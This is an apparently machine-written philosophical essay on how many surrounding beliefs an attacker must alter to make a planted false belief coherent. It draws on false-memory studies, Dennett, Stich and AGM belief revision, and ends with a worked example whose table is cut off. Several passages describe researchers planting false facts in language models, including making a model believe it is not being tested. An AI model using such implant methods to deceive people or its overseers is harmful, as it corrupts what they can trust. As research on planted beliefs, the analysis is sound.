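# How much an attacker must change to make a planted belief coherent

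## The question: what must change around a planted belief

A planted belief is one that a mind holds because of someone else's interference, not because of its own evidence or reasoning. Psychologists have planted false memories of childhood events in volunteers, and AI researchers now plant false facts in language models. In both cases, the mind already holds many other beliefs, and some of them conflict with the new one. An attacker who wants the planted belief to fit has to deal with these conflicts. It is an open question whether the attacker must deal with all of them or only those the victim will encounter.

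The best-known everyday case is a 1995 experiment by the psychologists Loftus and Pickrell. They mailed each of 24 college students a booklet with four short stories about the student's childhood. A parent or adult sibling had supplied three of them. In the fourth, which was false, the student got lost in a mall or department store at about age five, an elderly woman found the child crying, and the family was reunited. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* reports that the researchers fitted the false story to each student by asking the relative where the student usually shopped and with whom. The relative also confirmed that no such event had happened.

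Take one such student, call her Carla, who reads the booklet and comes to believe the story. She has told friends more than once that she never got lost as a child. She believes that her family first set foot in the city, where the mall stands, when she was six. Her mother retells every family mishap at every holiday and has never told this one. Carla also remembers perfectly well that she learned of the event from a booklet last month, and if she telephones her mother, her mother will deny it. (Carla's case assumes a careless brother who forgot the year of the move. Loftus and Pickrell's questions to the relatives would have kept such clashes down.)

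A booklet is a borderline way to plant a belief, because it is testimony, which is a kind of evidence. Carla's belief counts as planted because the researchers made the evidence up. The neurosurgeon in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's thought experiment, which he describes in Big Think's *Daniel Dennett*, is a purer case, since he writes a belief directly into a patient's brain.

### Stored beliefs, consequences and repairs

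Carla's belief about the year of the move is a *stored belief*, which she holds in memory. Her belief that she spent her fourth birthday outside the city is a *derived belief*, which she works out from stored beliefs when somebody asks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the difference with the planets. Someone who has stored that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on, and it is implausible that each of these is stored separately. The entry takes from Dennett the proposal that a person believes whatever she can swiftly derive from what she has stored. But swiftness comes in degrees, so there is no sharp boundary around what Carla believes, and an attacker will find it hard to know where to stop making changes.

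The attacker also needs to know which beliefs are stored and which are derived from them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Abe has stored two beliefs: that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy, and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob has stored that the party will support the subsidy, and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Both give the same answers about the party and about Smith. If an attacker then convinces both that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. The attacker may therefore need to make different further changes in each of them, even though they agreed beforehand.

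An *entailment* is a statement that must be true if certain other statements are true. For example, "Carla got lost in the city's mall at five" entails "Carla was in the city at five." The *closure* of a set of beliefs B, written Cn(B), is the set of everything those beliefs entail. This set is too large for anyone to hold in mind. The belief that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* entails that either Shakespeare or Charles Dickens wrote it, and it entails "Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* or X" for every sentence X in the language. The philosopher Isaac Levi, whose view the same entry reports, therefore treats the closure as what a person is *committed* to believing, which is much more than she actually believes.

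A *repair* is a further change that the attacker makes so that the rest of the mind fits the planted belief. Shifting the family's arrival in the city back to when Carla was four is a repair. It may require another if she remembers starting school in the old village. *Full repair* leaves no conflict in the closure of the victim's beliefs. If B is everything Carla has stored after the attacker has finished, including the planted belief, then full repair requires at least that its closure, Cn(B), never contain both a statement and its negation. Some conflicts fall short of contradiction. Her mother's silence at the holidays, for example, contradicts nothing but makes the story hard to believe, so a thorough attacker would have to deal with that too.

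The *examined set* contains only the belief's consequences that the victim, or someone questioning her, will consider, and it is much smaller than the closure. If a friend asks which mall it was, the set includes the fact that Carla was in the city at five. The sentence about Dickens will almost certainly never be part of it.

A *cover story* is an added belief that explains away several conflicts at once, and an attacker can sometimes find one. Suppose the attacker also gets Carla to believe that her parents were so ashamed of losing her that they agreed never to speak of it. That explains the missing holiday anecdote and, in advance, her mother's denial on the telephone. It doesn't explain the year of the move, and it has consequences of its own, since Carla would now have to explain why her brother broke the agreement.

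### Three things an attacker may want

How much an attacker must change around a planted belief depends on what the attacker wants the belief to do. Functionalists define a mental state by its typical causes and effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief typically leads a person to assert it when speaking sincerely, combines with her desires to produce intentions, and contributes to further inferences. An attacker may want only some of these effects.

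The least demanding aim is *assertion*, which means that Carla says she once got lost in a mall when someone asks about her childhood. The attacker has to remove only what would stop her from saying this, chiefly her stored belief that she never got lost. The year of the move can still conflict with the story as long as she does not connect the two. A person can assert something while showing few of the other signs of believing it. In Capgras delusion, a patient maintains that an impostor has replaced a family member, yet may go on living with the "impostor" and make little effort to find the missing relative. Some philosophers conclude that such delusions are not beliefs at all, but an attacker who wants only the assertion does not need Carla to believe it.

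A more ambitious attacker wants Carla to *use* the belief, by acting on it and reasoning from it. For example, she grips her own child's hand in shops and explains her dislike of crowds by what she believes happened to her. The repairs must then cover every stored belief that she would combine with the planted one when she actually draws an inference or makes a decision that depends on it. The number of such beliefs depends on the life she leads. The year of the move will come up if she becomes a family historian, but it may not if she never thinks about dates. The chain from belief to use can be long. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted in a language model the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F, then asked the model to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The planted temperature could affect the answer only through how fast ovens wear out.

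The hardest aim is *indistinguishability*, meaning that no examination could tell the planted belief from an honest one. The examiner may ask anything, check the answers against one another, and perhaps look inside the victim's head. The attacker can no longer count on any consequence of the belief going unexamined, so the repairs he needs grow towards full repair. Full repair may not be enough, though, because an honest belief has a history, and a mind free of contradictions could still carry physical traces of tampering. Full repair might also go too far, since honest people contradict themselves and a witness who never did would look odd.

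The three measures that Slocum and colleagues use for planted facts in models roughly correspond to the more demanding aims. They test whether the model applies the fact in related tasks, whether the fact survives challenge, and whether the model's internal states represent it as they represent genuine knowledge. One of their models was trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law (the real law is an inverse square). It used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. The planted belief therefore met the aim of use, at least in part, but was far from meeting the aim of indistinguishability.

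### Where the conflicts come from

The most obvious conflicts are with other stored beliefs, such as the year of Carla's move. How many of these the attacker must edit depends partly on how minds store beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two pictures. If beliefs are like a map, moving a mountain north also changes its distance from the coast and from everything else, so many repairs happen automatically. If beliefs are like sentences in a list, changing one changes no other until the thinker draws the inference, so the attacker has more entries to edit. The map picture makes it hard to see how anyone could hold inconsistent beliefs without keeping several maps, a problem the list picture avoids.

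A second source of conflict is the victim's memory of how she acquired the belief. A gap in that memory is usually harmless. *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* gives the example of people who firmly believe that someone celebrated their first birthday, though they don't remember it. Similarly, Carla need not remember the mall to believe in it. A memory that leads back to the attacker threatens the belief, such as the memory of the booklet or, in the surgical case, of a hospital stay that nobody can explain.

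Language models have a counterpart to this. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a small model to believe any false statement placed in a marked slot of its prompt, the text it receives before answering. They counted an answer as a failure if the model used the statement but cited the prompt as its source. Before training, the model almost always cited the prompt when it went along with a statement. Training on ten thousand false facts raised the success rate from 0.09 to 0.86 on simple questions about facts the model had not trained on.

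The exceptions were statements about events later than the model's original training data. On these, the method did worse on every test than training a separate model on each fact. The statements contradict nothing the model has stored. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation is that the model had no information about the events, so it attributed the statements to the context it had just read. A planted fact can therefore conflict with no stored belief and still fail because the model can identify where it came from.

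Evidence outside the mind can also contradict a planted belief, but this may take years. *Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them* (Burnell, Nash and colleagues, 2022) describes a participant who remembered a piece of metal flying into his eye during home renovations, and doctors telling him they could not remove it. Some years later, a doctor found no metal there. Another participant remembered a trip to a theme park that the whole family denied. As far as anyone knows, nobody had planted these memories. In the first experiment, 106 of 377 people reported a memory they no longer believed, which they had believed for nine years on average. In the second, the average was seven years. The durations varied widely in both experiments, and the averages leave out false memories that no one has yet exposed.

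Nothing the attacker changes in Carla's head will change what her mother says on the phone. The attacker can only prepare Carla to discount it, which is one use of a cover story, or control whom she talks to and what she reads.

### Two answers, and the minds they concern

According to *holism*, the view that a belief is what it is only through its connections with many other beliefs, the attacker must change everything, or nearly everything. On this view, Carla can believe that she got lost in a mall only if she also has beliefs about malls, mothers and what five-year-olds can do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the matching picture of memory, the philosopher W. V. Quine's "web of belief", in which a change to any belief can change the shape of the whole web. If the attacker left the surrounding web unchanged, Carla could repeat the planted sentence but would not believe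 it.

The opposite answer is that the attacker need not change anything outside the examined set. Finite minds follow few of the consequences of their beliefs, and the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's standard of *minimal rationality* requires an agent to make only some of the useful inferences and remove only some of the inconsistencies. The same encyclopedia describes a matching picture of memory called fragmentation, in which people keep beliefs in separate compartments and updating one belief need not change any other, even one that is logically related. Carla could keep her belief about the mall in one compartment and her belief about the year of the move in another for the rest of her life.

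Both answers are about minds in general, but the attacker's position varies greatly with the kind of mind. An attacker targeting a person has to guess what the victim has stored in memory, and mostly works through what the victim hears and reads.

A language model is more exposed. Anyone who holds its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can copy the model, question the copies and change the weights. One way to change them is synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on generated documents that treat a false fact as true. The "attackers" in this research are mostly safety researchers, who may want a model to believe, for example, that it is not being tested. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed. Sutradhar and Roger say that a model believes a fact when it behaves as if it does, and this definition is enough for counting repairs.

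Emulated minds, brains run as software, are still hypothetical. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve "emulation" for a model that reproduces a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causes. They contrast it with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the diary model will most likely output a fabricated answer, whereas an emulation would find the memory trace or report that there is none. An emulated Carla would therefore have real stored beliefs, which an attacker could look for and, in principle, read, rewrite and test on copies.

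Nothing like this exists yet, even for insects. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that nobody has uploaded a fly, despite popular demonstrations built on the fruit fly's wiring diagram, because the diagram counts the connections between neurons but omits their exact strengths and delays. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* treats a human brain running on a computer as plausible within a few decades. Even then, the attacker might have a record of every connection in Carla's brain without knowing which ones store the year her family moved, because inferring what a circuit does from its structure is still an unsolved problem, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

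## The argument that no belief can be planted alone

The holist answer owes much to Quine's (1951) *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, which argued against the idea that each scientific statement has its own set of experiences that would confirm or refute it. Quine held that statements are tested against experience together. He compared everything a person believes, from casual geography to the laws of logic, to a fabric that touches experience only at its edges. When an experience conflicts with these beliefs, the person has to change her mind about at least one of them, and because they are logically connected, that means changing her mind about some others.

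Quine's "some others" leaves open which beliefs must change, and he stresses how much choice there is. Suppose someone believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street, then walks the length of it and sees only wooden ones. She will most likely give up that belief and a few related ones about the street, without changing her beliefs about physics. But she could keep it by deciding that she had hallucinated or, at the extreme, by amending the laws of logic. Quine holds that any statement can be kept if one makes drastic enough adjustments elsewhere, and that no statement is safe from revision. People had even proposed giving up the law of excluded middle, which says that either a statement or its negation is true, to simplify quantum mechanics. In practice, people choose what to revise by favoring simplicity, and they tend to disturb the whole system as little as possible.

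This freedom of choice helps an attacker. Carla's belief that she got lost in the mall at five conflicts with her belief that her family first set foot in the city when she was six, but a small adjustment would reconcile them. Perhaps the family visited before it moved, or perhaps she was really six when she got lost. The tendency to disturb as little as possible works against the attacker, because the smallest adjustment may be to drop the planted belief. Quine was not describing a mind under attack, and it is unclear how far he was describing minds at all rather than how a reasonable scientist would proceed. Cherniak later criticised his picture for ignoring the limits of finite minds.

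### The brother in Cleveland

Dennett (1975) applied holism directly to planted beliefs in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, where he asks whether the brain stores beliefs as sentences in some neural script. If it does, anyone who can read the script should also be able to write in it. So he imagines a surgeon who rewires the brain of a man called Tom, as delicately as you like, to insert the false belief "I have an older brother living in Cleveland." Later, in a bar, a friend asks Tom whether he has any siblings. Tom says that he has an older brother living in Cleveland, and the friend asks for the brother's name.

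In the main text, Dennett considers two ways the conversation could continue. Tom may be baffled and take back his statement, since he has no older brother. Or he may say that he doesn't know the brother's name, deny knowing anything else about him, and keep asserting both that he is an only child and that he has an older brother in Cleveland. Dennett concludes that the surgeon has not wired in a belief in either case. When Tom takes back his statement, nothing remains that could be a belief. When he repeats the contradiction, the surgeon has produced something more like a tumour that makes him assent to a sentence.

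Tom might also unconsciously make up a web of beliefs to fit around the inserted one, as an oyster makes a pearl. This possibility appears only in a footnote, which credits it to Joan Straumanis. In the recorded talk *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, Dennett gives this outcome first. The patient says that the brother is named Alfonso, drives a taxi, and lives in the suburbs with his wife and two children.

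The fullest version is also the earliest, in the 1973 essay *Mechanism and Responsibility*, which Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1981) reprints together with the 1975 paper. In one case in the essay, the operation works, and Tom says that his brother is called Sam, answers many other obvious questions and tells stories about their childhood. To achieve this, the surgeon has inserted an indefinitely large number of beliefs and wiped out others, perhaps adding a selective amnesia to hide where the new beliefs meet the old. Dennett allows that Tom may not encounter a serious mismatch for a long time.

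So Dennett concludes that the surgeon can wire in one belief, but only by wiring in many others that cohere with it. After "many", the 1975 paper adds "indefinitely many?" in brackets. The question mark matters because wiring in indefinitely many beliefs would be a very different job from wiring in many.

### The argument, and the case of Mrs T

The reasoning behind Dennett's conclusion has two premises:

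1. A state counts as a belief only if it connects in the right ways with other beliefs.
2. A single implanted state lacks those connections.
3. Therefore, a surgeon who implants only that state has not planted a belief, and planting one belief means planting many.

Tom's case is not a clean test of the idea that a belief needs connections, because he also has many beliefs that contradict the implanted one. *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* (Stich, 1983) describes a cleaner case, that of Mrs T, who worked for the philosopher Stephen Stich's family when he was a child. She had followed politics closely as a young woman, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her sixties she would still recount it and explain its political effects. In her seventies her memory began to fail, although her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. She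 forgot where she had left her knitting, later the difference between the Senate and the House, and eventually who George Washington was.

Some weeks before her death, she could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but she did not know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination is, or whether its victim dies. She couldn't remember what dying is, or say whether she had died herself. When the questioner asked about McKinley again, she repeated that he was assassinated. Stich put the case to many people, and nearly all said that by then she no longer believed McKinley was assassinated.

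Mrs T's sentence was left behind when she lost the beliefs around it, rather than planted. Stich also describes a man called Paul, whose position is closer to that of an attacker's victim. A strange accident imprints one sentence of a far-future science in Paul's head, to the effect that hydrogen atoms are a certain kind of flower. He sometimes says it aloud, but he has no other beliefs from that science for it to combine with. Stich thinks that, by the standards of common sense, Paul's sentence hardly counts as a belief.

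### Whether a belief needs other beliefs

Stich tells these stories to attack what he calls the narrow causal account, which holds that what makes a state the belief it is depends on how it *would* interact with other states if they were present. If someone restored Mrs T's memories, her surviving sentence would combine with "assassinated people die" to produce "McKinley is dead", just as it used to. So on this view it is still the belief that McKinley was assassinated, and Paul shares a belief with the scientists of the future. If the narrow causal account is right, a surgeon can plant one belief without any others, though it will not produce further beliefs until the person has others it can combine with.

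Stich's only evidence against this is people's judgments about what someone believes in such cases, and he admits that it is weak. These judgments often change with the wording of the question, and he says he would be very uncomfortable resting his case on them alone. He also idealises Mrs T's case. Real patients like her often lose other faculties as well as memory, so their answers might come partly from a failure to reason.

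If isolation disqualified a belief, it would also disqualify much of what honest people say they believe. As Stich points out, most literate Americans will affirm that E = mc², but for those who know little science, the belief has few connections to anything else. Dennett similarly remembers from Chekhov's *Three Sisters* that Balzac was married in Berditchev. He would give that answer if offered a thousand dollars for it, but he doesn't count it among his beliefs.

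An attacker can mostly ignore the dispute over the word "belief", because both sides agree about what Mrs T can do. She can say the sentence, but she can't conclude from it that McKinley is dead, or find it odd if somebody reports having met him last week. That is enough for an attacker who wants only the assertion, but useless to one who wants her to act on the belief or reason from it.

### From some connections to all of them

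If a belief does need other beliefs, the attacker's next concern is how many it needs and whether it needs particular ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* sets out the usual argument for "all of them", stated for the meanings of words. The argument is that all of an expression's inferential properties (roughly, what one can infer from it and what one can infer it from) are part of its meaning, because some of them must be, and if some are, all are.

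Atomists and molecularists reject this conclusion for different reasons. Atomists usually deny that any of these inferences are part of a belief's meaning. In their view, a thought can have its content independently of other thoughts. Molecularists accept that some of the inferences are part of the meaning but deny that the rest must be too. A molecularist might say that nobody can believe McKinley was assassinated without believing he died, but that someone can believe it without knowing it happened in Buffalo.

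Quine's essay is the main obstacle for molecularists. The link between assassination and death looks like an analytic truth, one that holds because of what the words mean, while the link to Buffalo looks like a matter of fact. Quine argued that there is no boundary between the two kinds of truth. If he is right, molecularists can't use that boundary to say which connections make a belief what it is, and holists conclude that all of them do.

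In *Holism* (1991), Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argue that holists have not earned this conclusion. To need some other beliefs is not yet to need any particular ones, and the difference lies in the order of "everyone" and "some". Write B(x, p) for "x believes p", and let q be a statement other than p. Then compare:

- For every x, if B(x, p), then there is some q such that B(x, q).
- There is some q such that, for every x, if B(x, p), then B(x, q).

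The first claim is that everyone who believes p also believes something else. The second is that there is one further thing they all believe. The first does not entail the second, just as "everyone has a mother" does not entail "someone is everyone's mother". The cases of Mrs T and Paul support at most the first claim. Someone who believes that McKinley was assassinated may need other beliefs about killing, death or presidents, but these could differ from person to person. If no particular further belief is necessary, the holist has no starting point for arguing that all of them are.

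LePore's *Reflections on Holism* distinguishes atomic, anatomic and holistic properties. Roughly, a thing can have an atomic property on its own, an anatomic property only if at least one other thing has it too, and a holistic property only if a great many others do. Being a sibling is anatomic, since Tom can't be a sibling unless somebody else is one. Being a belief might also be anatomic, in which case a surgeon could not plant a belief by itself in an empty head but might need to add only one or two others.

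The objection defeats the argument as it stands, but it leaves open how many of a belief's connections to other beliefs count. Yen (2017) argues that anyone who takes the middle position, that some connections count and others don't, needs a principled difference in kind between them. That is a fair demand to make of a theory of meaning, but failing to meet it wouldn't show that every connection counts. For example, when Mrs T forgot where she had left her knitting, nobody would have said that she had begun to lose her belief about McKinley.

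In *A Content Theory of Belief*, another chapter of the same 1983 book, Stich asks when during her illness she lost the belief that McKinley was assassinated. He finds no such moment. Her belief became less and less the belief that McKinley was assassinated. Similarly, if Paul acquired the sentences of the future theory one at a time, his beliefs would gradually become more like the scientists', and at no point would he suddenly share them. Stich therefore treats "having the same belief" as a matter of similarity, which comes in degrees. Similarity depends partly on how far the surrounding beliefs match.

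A holist could reply that even forgetting the knitting changed what Mrs T believed about McKinley, by a very small amount. This reply implies that no two people ever have exactly the same belief, and that nobody keeps exactly the same one from one day to the next. *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (Pessin, 1995) accepts that holism has problems of this sort in principle but argues that it can avoid them in practice. Even if the reply is right, it doesn't make the attacker's job harder, because if honest believers never match one another exactly, a planted belief doesn't need to match theirs exactly either.

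According to Stich, how much similarity is enough depends on why one is asking. He imagines two quiz show producers who want a child, Alice, to win a small sum but not the grand prize. One suggests asking her, for the grand prize, what E equals in Einstein's famous equation. The other, who has interviewed her, objects that she knows that. Here it seems natural to say that Alice believes that E = mc². If she had to solve a problem with the equation, we would be inclined to deny that she believes it. So the number of connections an attacker must supply may depend on what the attacker wants the belief for. Alice has enough to answer a quiz question but far too few to do physics.

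### Whether the implant is really isolated

Dennett's argument also needs the premise that a single implant lacks the connections that beliefs require. That premise fits Mrs T and Paul much better than it fits Tom. Tom knows what brothers are, that they normally have names, that an older brother was born first, and where Cleveland is. If the surgeon writes the sentence so that Tom understands it, this knowledge applies to it without further surgery. Tom could infer that his parents had another child and that he has a relative in Ohio.

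Tom lacks particulars such as a name, a face and memories of growing up together. But people can believe in relatives they know almost nothing about. An adoption agency might tell a woman that she has an older brother living in Cleveland and refuse to tell her more. She would believe it, and if a friend asked for his name, she could explain why she didn't know it. Tom has no such explanation, which seems to be why only his ignorance sounds mad. Adding one belief about how he learned of the brother might make his story more coherent than adding a hundred childhood anecdotes would, although other beliefs would then have to change to fit the new one.

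Tom's other problem is that he believes he is an only child. The implant can contradict that belief only if it is about Tom and about siblings, so it must be fairly well connected to his other beliefs. Paul's sentence about hydrogen contradicts nothing he believes, because it means almost nothing to him. An implant that conflicts with many beliefs therefore can't be too isolated to count as a belief.

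Dennett also rejects the contradictory Tom because he requires a store of beliefs to be consistent "in the main". We tolerate a little inconsistency in a believer, but large-scale illogicality means either that the person has a serious defect or that we have misread his beliefs. Tom fails badly because he puts both halves of the contradiction into one sentence and sees nothing wrong. If he held the two beliefs but never brought them together, he would be much like everyone else.

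The surgeon can also write fewer beliefs than Tom has to end up with, because people derive most of their beliefs instead of storing them. Dennett says that he could list more than a thousand things he believes about salt, among them that tweed coats are not made of it, and no brain has room to store every such belief separately. If the surgeon added a modest number of stored beliefs about a brother, Tom could therefore derive indefinitely many others. The patient who invents Alfonso the taxi driver leaves the surgeon even less to write, and experiments on confabulation suggest that people do sometimes supply such material.

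### What a belief is and what happens to it afterwards

The word "holism" covers two claims that the Cleveland story makes easy to confuse. One is that a state isn't a belief unless it has enough connections to other states. The other is that when a new belief enters a mind, either revisions spread outwards from it or the conflicts force it out. Mrs T's case is evidence only about the first claim, which concerns what belief is. Quine's field metaphor concerns the second, how beliefs change, at least where he describes truth values shifting in response to experience.

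Dennett uses Tom's retraction for both purposes, and his descriptions of it don't quite agree. In the 1973 essay, Tom has an induced belief that lasts only a moment once he uncovers it, and Dennett would hold him responsible for anything rash he did while he held it. In the recorded talk, Dennett takes the same retraction to show that the surgeon never wired in a belief. The earlier description seems better, because people often give up real beliefs after a moment's reflection. A woman who thinks it is Tuesday drops the belief when she remembers that yesterday was Sunday, and nobody says that she never had it. Tom's retraction shows that a lone implant is likely to be short-lived, but this is a prediction that could be false for some victims.

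The 1973 essay does link the two claims. Dennett was responding to a dispute between the philosophers Alasdair MacIntyre and Antony Flew. MacIntyre had said that causing people to change their beliefs by brainwashing or drugs "is not a possible concept". Flew replied that a state is a belief because of how the person is disposed to behave, now and later, however he came by it. Dennett answered that a belief is essentially something its owner has endorsed because it conforms with the rest of his beliefs. A surgeon can induce a large network of false beliefs, but however skilled the surgery, whether they last as beliefs depends on how they fare against conflicting evidence.

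Dennett applies this to a surgeon who operates on hardened criminals to make them believe that honesty is the best policy. If the operation leaves their rationality intact, he says, the surgeon has implanted a suggestion, more than a belief, and removed the prejudices that stood in its way. Given the right evidence, the criminals then form the belief themselves, and on this account every victim of a planted belief helps to form it.

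This test is less severe for an attacker than it sounds, because Dennett adds that the owner may endorse a belief "by commission or omission". Tom endorses by omission any belief he has had the chance to question but has let stand. Facts that conflict with a planted belief can't stop him from endorsing it if he never thinks of them. The planted belief therefore only has to fit with the other beliefs he happens to consider, which may be few.

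Carla's case shows that holism about what belief is can be true even if most conflicts between beliefs go unnoticed. She has many beliefs about malls, mothers, crowds and small children, and these give her belief about the mall all the connections that holism could plausibly require. Yet she may never consider that belief together with her belief about the year of the move, and this kind of holism doesn't imply that she will.

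The same goes for the most extreme version of holism, on which every connection helps to make a belief what it is. The contradiction with the year of the move would then be part of what makes Carla's belief the one it is. Removing the contradiction would give her a slightly different belief, but holism gives no reason why she must have that one. Holism requires full repair only if we also assume that a mind will notice every conflict among its beliefs, or that it stops being a believer if it doesn't. Dennett's successful surgery, after which Tom goes for a long time without a serious mismatch, doesn't fit the first assumption, and his talk of slack rules out the second.

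Dennett asks when we should excuse Tom for acting on the surgeon's falsehoods, supposing that the operation has not seriously damaged Tom's rationality. He answers that we should if the falsehoods cover so much, and fit together so well, that Tom would not discover them by taking ordinary care. Dennett offers this only as a standard for blame, and does not define belief by it. A surgeon could meet it and still leave any number of conflicts in places where Tom would never look if he took only ordinary care.

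## What repairing every consequence would take

Full repair seems impossible at first, because Tom's beliefs have infinitely many consequences. Any consequence of having a brother in Cleveland could clash with something that follows from his other beliefs, and a surgeon who checked the consequences one at a time would never finish.

The surgeon doesn't have to, because the consequences can contradict each other only if the beliefs they follow from are inconsistent. Call Tom's stored beliefs B, and suppose that B is consistent, meaning that every belief in B is true in some possible situation. By the definition of entailment, whatever B entails is also true in that situation. No statement is both true and false in the same situation, so the closure, Cn(B), never contains both a statement and its negation, even though it is infinite.

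Removing every contradiction, then, means making a finite list of beliefs consistent. If the planted belief doesn't contradict itself, the attacker would at most have to delete every other stored belief, although a holist would say that nothing left in Tom's head would then count as a belief.

The surgeon doesn't have to edit derived beliefs separately. Before the operation, if asked whether his father had other children, Tom would have said no, inferring this from his belief that he is an only child. Once the surgeon deletes that belief and anything else that supports the answer, Tom will stop giving it. Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, describe minds of this kind formally. They assume that an agent uses some finite computation to derive its other beliefs from what it has explicitly learned, but they don't specify the computation. In their logic, one can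 reason soundly about another agent's beliefs by simulating that computation. A surgeon with a good enough simulation of Tom could therefore edit the simulation's stored beliefs first and see what Tom would say.

Some conclusions do need repair, because Tom saved them. Suppose he once drew a family tree at school, counted four grandchildren for his grandmother (himself and three cousins), and has remembered the number since. He worked this out partly from having no siblings, but deleting that premise doesn't delete the total, which he now stores as a separate belief. A surgeon looking for everything in Tom's head about brothers could easily miss it. The tree itself may still hang in his aunt's hallway, and surgery on Tom won't change it. So the attacker has to go through stored beliefs, saved conclusions and any records Tom will trust when he sees them.

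### Which old belief to give up

Philosophers and computer scientists have a formal theory of how a set of beliefs should change to fit a new one. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set it out in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985), and it goes by their initials, AGM. They represent a person's beliefs as a set K that already contains all its own consequences, so that K = Cn(K). Revising K by a new statement p gives a new set, K \* p, which has to meet several conditions:

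- p is in K \* p.
- K \* p is consistent, unless p contradicts itself.
- If p conflicts with nothing in K, nothing leaves K.

When p does conflict with K, revision takes two steps. The person removes enough from K that it no longer entails the negation of p, and then adds p together with everything that now follows. In symbols, with K ÷ ¬p for what remains after the first step:

K \* p = Cn((K ÷ ¬p) ∪ {p})

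Logic alone doesn't settle the first step. Suppose Tom believes that he has no relatives in Ohio and that Cleveland is in Ohio, and the surgeon gives him a belief that he has a brother in Cleveland. He could give up his belief about relatives, or keep it and decide that Cleveland is in Indiana, which is just as consistent. AGM consider all the largest parts of K that don't entail ¬p. They then add a *selection function*, which picks the best of these parts by a standard that has to come from outside the logic. The person keeps whatever the chosen parts have in common.

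Gärdenfors and Makinson later suggested ordering beliefs by *entrenchment*, roughly how unwilling a person is to give each one up. Tom's beliefs about geography are probably more entrenched than his beliefs about distant relatives, so he will keep believing that Cleveland is in Ohio. But this ordering is particular to Tom, and an attacker has to find it out or guess it. Quine had earlier made much the same point informally.

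The AGM condition that p is always in the result describes what the attacker wants, but Tom may well reject the planted belief about the brother instead. Later theorists worked out versions in which a person can reject the new statement, and these better describe a victim whose reasoning still works.

Because K contains all its own consequences, AGM's theory also doesn't separate what Tom has stored from what he would derive, a distinction that matters a great deal to an attacker. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed an alternative that starts with a *belief base*, a set of statements that need not contain its own consequences. Abe and Bob agree about the steel subsidy but have stored different things, so they have the same closure but different bases. Hansson's theory can therefore explain why the same news changes their minds differently. It also fits the surgeon's job better, since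 the surgeon can edit a base but not an infinite set.

Hansson's *kernel contraction*, a method for removing an unwanted statement from a set of beliefs, nearly gives a way to count repairs. It identifies every kernel, a group of stored beliefs that together entail the statement but would not if any one were missing, and removes at least one belief from each. For an attacker, the unwanted statement is the negation of the planted belief, so each kernel is a conflict, a group of old beliefs that can't all be true if the planted one is.

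### The cheapest set of changes

The *smallest repair* is the cheapest set of changes that removes every conflict. If every change is a deletion, it is the set R of stored beliefs with the lowest total cost such that the rest of B, together with the planted belief p, is consistent:

choose R ⊆ B to minimise the sum of cost(b) for b in R, so that (B \ R) ∪ {p} is consistent.

If every deletion counts equally, the smallest repair is the one with the fewest deletions. An attacker would rarely weight them equally, because some beliefs are harder to remove or easier to overlook.

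Statistical offices have worked on a version of this problem for fifty years. Survey answers often contradict one another, and the office wants to make them consistent while changing as few as possible. In *An Integrated Framework for Rule-Based Data Editing*, Massoli (2026) gives the example of a household that reports a housing allowance larger than its total spending on housing, which the survey's rules forbid. The office can lower the allowance, or it can change "yes, we received an allowance" to "no". The second fix creates a new conflict, because a household with no allowance mustn't report an amount, so the office must also blank out the amount. Changing at least one answer in every initial conflict is therefore necessary but may not be enough, and the office has to check the whole record again after each change.

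Massoli also distinguishes between checking that a correction made the record consistent and proving that it was the cheapest one. The office can check consistency directly, however it found the correction. It can prove that the correction was the cheapest if it can show that no other would cost less. Both points also apply to Tom.

### Counting the repairs for a brother in Cleveland

Suppose that these ten beliefs are all that Tom has stored on the subject:

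1. I have no brothers or sisters, not even half-siblings.
2. I was my mother's first child.
3. Nobody but my parents and me lived in our house while I was growing up.
4. I have no relatives in Ohio.
5. Cleveland is in Ohio.
6. Nobody forgets a brother they grew up with.
7. I have no childhood memories of a brother.
8. If my father had another child, he would have told me when I was a boy.
9. Five years ago I told a doctor, truthfully, that I knew of no siblings.
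10. My grandmother had four grandchildren, my three cousins and me.

Belief 1 entails belief 2, but Tom has stored each separately, because his mother often tells the story of her first time in a maternity ward. Deleting belief 1 would therefore leave belief 2 in place.

The surgeon might plant either of two brothers. The first is a full brother who grew up in the same house as Tom and now lives in Cleveland. The second is a half-brother in Cleveland, the son of Tom's father and an earlier girlfriend, whom Tom heard of only last year. The conflicts are these:

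| Stored beliefs in conflict with the planted one | Brother who grew up with Tom | Half-brother heard of last year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no |
| 4 and 5 together | yes | yes |
| 6 and 7 together | yes | no |
| 6 and 9 together | yes | no |
| 8 | no | yes |
| 10 | yes | yes |

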